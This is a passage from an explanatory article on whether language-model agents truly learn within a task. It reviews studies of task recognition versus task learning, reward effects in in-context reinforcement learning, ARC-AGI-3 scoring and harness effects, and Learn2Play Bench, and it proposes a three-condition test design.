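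To find the source of an improvement, an experimenter can delete the record, empty the outside memory, or keep to one fixed version of the model, and see which of these stops it. If the model runs on a company's computers, the last test relies on the company's assurance that the version has not changed. The experimenter can also give the notes in outside memory to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy does just as well on its first attempt, the gain comes from the information about the task in the notes, and the agent has not become a better learner.

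Notes can also contain things the model knew before it played. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) allows for this by comparing advice a model writes from a game's rules alone with advice it writes after five rounds of play. Experience produced measurable improvements, but advice written by people helped more.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Showing a language model a few labelled examples before a question often improves its answer. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In *task recognition*, the model uses the examples to identify a familiar task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and then relies on what it already knew. In *task learning*, the model learns a link between inputs and labels that it did not already know. Pan and colleagues changed the labels to separate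 the two, because only task learning needs each example to be labelled correctly.

| Design | Labels on the examples | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct, in ordinary words | Recognition and learning |
| Random | Ordinary words, assigned at random | Recognition only |
| Abstract | Correct, but replaced by numbers, letters or symbols | Learning only |

The abstract design used a new assignment of symbols for every question, because even "0" was associated with "negative" in the models' training. It also omitted any wording that described the task.

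The experiments compared random labels, abstract labels and the correct words on 16 sets of classification problems, using models of 350 million to 175 billion weights. With random labels and only eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model already beat guessing by about ten points, but larger models and more examples added little. With abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while large ones kept improving. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the correct words. The improvement was slower on harder problems, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

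This is good evidence that large models can use the pairing of inputs and labels, though they had little to learn. A model that already recognises positive reviews only has to learn which of two symbols means "positive", and one example could in principle be enough. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps new symbols onto concepts from its training.

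### Whether the rewards matter

In Pan and colleagues' tests the model received correct answers, but an agent that learns by trial and error gets only its own attempts and the rewards they earned. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) claims that language models can improve from this alone, which it calls *in-context reinforcement learning*. In the paper's best-known test, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Before each new attempt it read all its earlier ones, with a numerical reward after each step. It solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and only the best was kept.

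Both figures count a problem as solved once any attempt has succeeded, so they would rise even for an agent that guessed afresh each time, like agent A in the lever game. The independent attempts show the success rate from guessing alone, and 90% is well above it. But GPT-4.1 produced the rewards in this test itself, by judging after each step whether it could still reach 24. The agent therefore received no outside information, and its progress shows that it could use its own judgement well on a familiar kind of puzzle.

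Song and colleagues also set every reward to zero, and performance fell. But a zero marks each attempt as a failure, so this is different from giving no reward at all. In a more convincing test, the model had to reproduce the abstracts of scientific papers that appeared after its training ended. It kept improving over 200 attempts, while the alternatives soon levelled off. The score measured how much of the real abstract an attempt contained, so it could also rise just because the attempts got longer.

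Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested the rewards more thoroughly in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They let a model with nine billion weights retry 40 tasks from each of three collections. MBPP+ and HumanEval+ contain programming exercises, where the reward is the share of tests that the program passes. The third, ScienceWorld, is a text game about school science experiments. The model saw its earlier attempts with true rewards, reversed rewards, random rewards or no rewards. The table shows how much the true rewards changed the final score, with 95% intervals.

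| Collection | Scale of scores | True minus random rewards | True minus no rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | About 80 points | −0.76 (−9.40 to 7.86) | 1.96 (−6.73 to 10.64) |
| MBPP+ | 0 to 1 | 0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | 0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) |
| HumanEval+ | 0 to 1 | 0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | 0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) |

All six intervals include zero. Even when the rewards were reversed, so that the worst attempts had the best scores, the model did clearly better than it did without a record, and its curve stayed closer to the one with true rewards.

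A second experiment gave six models a record of the same five attempts at each task and changed only the rewards. Of 360 pairings of a model with a task, 213 showed no improvement over having no record. In 133, the model improved but did at least as well with random or reversed rewards. In only 14, the model did best with the true rewards. If rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards would do best in about a third of the 147 improved cases, or 49. Ties count against the true rewards and were probably common, so the count of 14 is a poor guide to how much rewards matter.

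Kwon and colleagues' explanation is that models copy the attempts they are shown. In one test, 16% of a model's programs matched one of ten stored attempts when it could not see them, compared with 34% when it saw them without rewards. Marking all ten as failures lowered the figure only to about 27%, and telling the model not to repeat them left it at 30%. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised the share of programs that copied it exactly from 3% to about 13%, a far larger change than any reward produced.

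On MBPP+, the model's earlier programs were about as useful when they no longer made sense. The average score was 0.245 with the original programs in view and 0.243 after the researchers had scrambled the lines in the middle of each. The score fell to 0.122 with programs written for a different exercise. In ScienceWorld, though, attempts at a different task worked about as well as the model's own history.

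These results are strongest for the programming exercises, where the reward is the only feedback. In ScienceWorld, the record also contains the game's replies, such as that a sink is now running or that a command did not work. An agent can learn from those replies without any rewards, so removing the rewards does not remove all the feedback. The form of the reward also mattered. Reversing the rewards in ScienceWorld did lower performance when the researchers replaced the numbers with phrases such as "partial failure" and "success".

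Kwon and colleagues' results may differ from Song and colleagues' partly because the models differed and partly because the feedback did. In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues marked the individual actions that had earned points, whereas Kwon and colleagues gave a total for each attempt, so the model had to work out which actions had helped. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion weights, and Pan and colleagues had found that smaller models are the ones that rely on recognition. The results from Kwon and colleagues are therefore a reason to run the reward check on every new model, but they don't establish how the largest models behave.

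### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test agents on games they have not seen before. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells with a few controls. The player gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games leave out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. Random play should pass a level less than once in 10,000 tries, except on the easy opening levels.

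The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a typical successful person needed h actions to finish a level on first meeting it, and the agent needed a, then

level score = (h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people. In a game with five levels, the game score is the weighted average

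(1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + 3 × s₃ + 4 × s₄ + 5 × s₅) / 15

where s₁ to s₅ are the level scores and an unfinished level scores zero. The final result is the average over all games.

An agent that matches people on three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. The score mixes how far an agent gets with how much experience it needs. Slow learning lowers the score because exploring a level uses up actions, but so does carrying out a plan. Prior knowledge of how such games work also saves actions, and the score does not separate it from fast learning.

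The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and guards the other 55 more closely for its competition. To show why scores on the public games mean little, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying the moves of human players. The program only retrieves stored moves, so it fails on the hidden games, which are also harder than the public ones and largely use different mechanics.

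Hidden games are less effective if a developer trains a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting, and suspects that something like it happened with its two earlier tests. It tries to discount such preparation by running every model on the same minimal *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's replies back to the game. No harness can rule out preparation that is already in the weights, but using the same minimal one for every model does rule out strategies that people build into the software. In one early trial, a specially written harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, while on another game the model scored 0.0% with and without it.

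### Two scores for one model

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation reported that it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on the 55 hidden games used for commercial models. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

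The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses at each setting, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The software alone adds 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low setting. The model's weights are the same in both columns, but it can consult more of its earlier work in one than in the other, so the gap resembles the drop after an experimenter clears part of a network's memory. Access to earlier work may also explain why the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning on the Standard harness. Without hidden reasoning, it may write more of its thinking into its visible notes,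 which that harness keeps.

The same effect appeared with OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining the reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled Sol's score. News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol.

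On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the foundation credits Astra with a step change in how efficiently it learns to solve new environments. The action counts support this as a claim about speed. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It could not have won by luck, and it recorded in its notes the rules and positions it had worked out. But action counts, like any count of steps, don't include computation.

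The scores are much weaker evidence that Astra has learned to learn. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games it was trained on, and a model trained on thousands would need fewer actions to recognise a familiar kind of lock or maze. ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

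Plotting the models in order of release gives a steep curve, from 0.5% to 7.8% to 62.7% in about six months. Each point is a different agent with different weights and a different training history, and the horizontal axis is calendar time, so the rise reflects what the companies changed between models rather than how any one model learned within a task.

In a later result, the system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games. Entrants have no network access and must finish the whole set within nine hours, so a model like Astra, which runs on its owner's servers, could not take part. Because the conditions differed, comparing the two results doesn't show which system is better.

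### A test that an outsider can run

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test to what an outsider needs. It uses 20 text games invented for the test, with deliberately odd hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. Each agent plays a game five or ten times in a series, and completes three such series, each starting with an empty memory. The *learning gain* is the average score in the last few attempts minus the average in the first few, on a common scale.

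The researchers ran the same models with a full record of earlier attempts and with none.

| Model | Gain with the record | Gain without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.9 | 0.3 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.4 | −5.1 | 16.5 |

The two models benefited equally when compared with the runs that had no record, although Kimi K3 appears to have learned more if we look only at the first column. The runs with no record included a change of −5.1 even though nothing carried over between attempts, so a change of five points can come from chance or from some attempts being harder than others.

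Software also mattered. Claude Opus 5 gained 21.3 points with a harness that let it look up earlier results and run calculations before acting. Among the models tested with that harness, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, but Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain, 25.2 points compared with 23.0 for Opus 5.5. The larger gain doesn't mean Qwen learned faster. In a series of ten attempts, an agent that scores 0 once and 100 from then on has a gain of only 33, because two of its first three attempts are already perfect, while an agent that scores 0 three times before succeeding can have a gain of 100.

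Li and colleagues' comparison still leaves open the possibility that Kwon and colleagues raised, that a record helps because it contains attempts to copy. One more condition deals with that. The whole test would go as follows:

1. Invent a game with several possible hidden rules that look the same to the player, and draw one at random for each series of attempts. If the rule is always the odd one, a model that expects trick questions can guess it.
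2. Keep the game private, and retire it after testing a model that runs on a company's servers, because the company receives every move.
3. Run the series with no record, with a true record, and with a false one. To make the false record, replay the agent's own moves under a different hidden rule and keep the feedback that results.
4. Allow the same number of attempts and the same number of actions in all three conditions, since an agent that acts more often also sees more.
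5. Keep the model version, harness and reasoning setting fixed, and repeat with enough rules and fresh series to measure the variation.

| What the agent relies on | No record | True record | False record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the answer | High from the start | High from the start | High, unless the record misleads it |
| Its own attempts as models to copy | Flat | Rises | Rises about as much |
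| Feedback | Flat | Rises | Stays flat or falls |

An agent that matches the last row uses feedback from a task it could not have known, but testing whether earlier tasks gave it that ability requires the same model at an earlier stage of training. Developers have such versions, and some publish them. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studied how task recognition and task learning develop during training. It found that the two abilities compete, and that stronger competition went with poorer use of examples. Running the three conditions on a series of earlier versions of the model would show when in training it began to use feedback.
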